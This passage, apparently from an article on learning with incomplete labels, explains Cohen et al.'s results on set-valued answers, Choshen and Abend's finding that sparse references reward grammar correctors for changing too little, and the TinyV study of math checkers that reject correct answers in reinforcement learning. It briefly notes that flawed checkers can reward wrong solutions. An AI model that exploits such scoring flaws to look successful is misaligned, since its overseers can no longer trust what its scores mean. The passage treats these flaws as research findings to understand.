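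Cohen and colleagues do have a positive result. If the true rule is on the learner's list, a simple method finds a hypothesis with high precision and recall. It discards every hypothesis that leaves out a training answer and, among the rest, picks the one with the smallest sets, measured by the sum of the logarithms of their sizes. This is the maximum-likelihood choice, because a set of size *n* gives each of its answers a probability of 1/*n*. Sets that are too large lose on size, and sets that are too small soon miss a training answer. For instance, a rule that includes four of five valid answers has only a 1% chance of surviving 20 examples. The number of examples required grows in proportion to

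log(|*H*| / *δ*) / *ε*

where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses on the list, *ε* is the largest acceptable error in precision and in recall, and *δ* is the accepted risk of failure. Because of the logarithm, even a very long list needs only moderately more data.

If the true rule is not on the list of candidates, no amount of data guarantees the best choice. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example in which each input has 12 possible answers. Rule 1 always returns answers 1 to 8, and rule 2 always returns answers 5 to 12. In world A, the valid answers for half of the inputs are 1 to 8. Each of the other inputs has only two valid answers, one from 5 to 8 and one from 9 to 12. World B swaps the roles of answers 1 to 4 and answers 9 to 12.

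| | Precision of rule 1 | Precision of rule 2 | Recall of either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 56% | 38% | 75% |
| World B | 38% | 56% | 75% |

In both worlds, half of the training answers come evenly from 1 to 8 and half evenly from 5 to 12. The data are the same, so nobody can tell which rule is better. If the error is the average of the losses in precision and recall, Cohen and colleagues show that the best guarantee is between 1.05 and 5 times the error of the best hypothesis on the list, but they leave the exact factor open. They also show that a learner can find a hypothesis that never returns a wrong answer, if the list contains one and the valid sets are not too large.

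The proof requires that no input appears twice in the data, which suggests that collecting a second independent answer for some inputs would help. In the example, the two answers would often match for inputs with two valid answers but rarely for inputs with eight, so they would show which world the data came from. Real labels are harder to learn from than this model implies, because annotators seldom pick a valid answer at random.

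### When it pays to leave errors alone

Incomplete labels can also teach a system to do too little. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, studied programs that correct the grammar of sentences by language learners. A program earns credit if its output matches one of a few reference corrections. When it detects a possible error, it can correct the phrase or leave it alone. Leaving it alone earns more credit on average if

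*p*<sub>correct</sub> × *p*<sub>coverage</sub> < 1 − *p*<sub>detect</sub>

Here *p*<sub>correct</sub> is the chance that the program's correction is valid, *p*<sub>coverage</sub> is the chance that a valid correction is among the references, and *p*<sub>detect</sub> is the chance that the phrase is wrong. Suppose the phrase has an 80% chance of being wrong and the program's correction has a 60% chance of being valid. With complete references, correcting the phrase earns credit 60% of the time and leaving it alone earns credit 20% of the time. If the references contain only a quarter of valid corrections, correcting the phrase earns credit 15% of the time, so leaving it alone is better. Scores that penalise wrong corrections more heavily than missed errors strengthen the incentive to leave phrases alone.

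Real references are very incomplete. Choshen and Abend used corrections that crowd workers wrote for 52 short sentences to estimate that a sentence has about 1,350 different corrections on average. Most of these are rare, but annotators accepted even the rarest 78% of the time. With the usual two references, a perfect program that corrects sentences as people do would score only 0.42 on F<sub>0.5</sub>, a combination of precision and recall that favours precision. Two existing programs scored higher.

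Those programs also made far fewer changes than people. In one set of human corrections, 36 sentences had six changed words, while no program changed six words in more than five sentences. The gap was widest for errors with many possible corrections, such as a poorly chosen verb. Cautious design could also explain this, so Choshen and Abend ran a more direct test. For each sentence, they took one program's 100 best candidate corrections and selected the one that scored highest against the references. As they added references, the selected corrections changed more words.

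### When a checker rejects correct solutions

Language models often learn to solve mathematics problems through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a checker compares each final answer with the recorded one, and training makes the accepted solutions more likely. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The checker usually rejected correct answers because their wording, formatting or notation differed from the recorded answer. The paper's abstract applies the 38.5% figure to all of the model's responses, but the figure covers only the rejected ones.

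A common training method, GRPO, converts each solution's reward (1 if accepted, 0 if not) into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the problem) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, the advantages depend on the checker as follows:

| Checker's verdict on the two correct solutions | Accepted correct solution | Rejected correct solution | Wrong solution |
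|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | +1.73 | | −0.58 |
| Accepts one | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rejects both | | 0 | 0 |

A correct solution that the checker rejects has the same effect on training as a wrong one, just as an unlabeled positive is treated as a negative in contrastive training. If the checker rejects every solution to a problem, the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in one training run, the checker accepted no solution for 50% of the problems, while the language models accepted none for 35%.

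To recover the rejected answers, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, that rechecks whatever the rules reject. It added 6% to the cost of training. The table shows the accuracy of two models after training with each checker:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
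| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The gain is large and consistent only on HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. A language model graded that test, while the rule-based checker graded the other three and may have rejected correct answers there too. The training questions were also ones where the checker was known to have rejected correct answers, so the benefit is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

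TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so its mistakes reward wrong solutions. That is risky in reinforcement learning, because training makes rewarded solutions more common, including wrong ones that the checker accepts. Developers can avoid both false rejections and false acceptances by training only on problems with simple numerical answers. But when Xu and colleagues trained the same two models on such problems, the models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than when they were trained on harder-to-check problems with the flawed checker.
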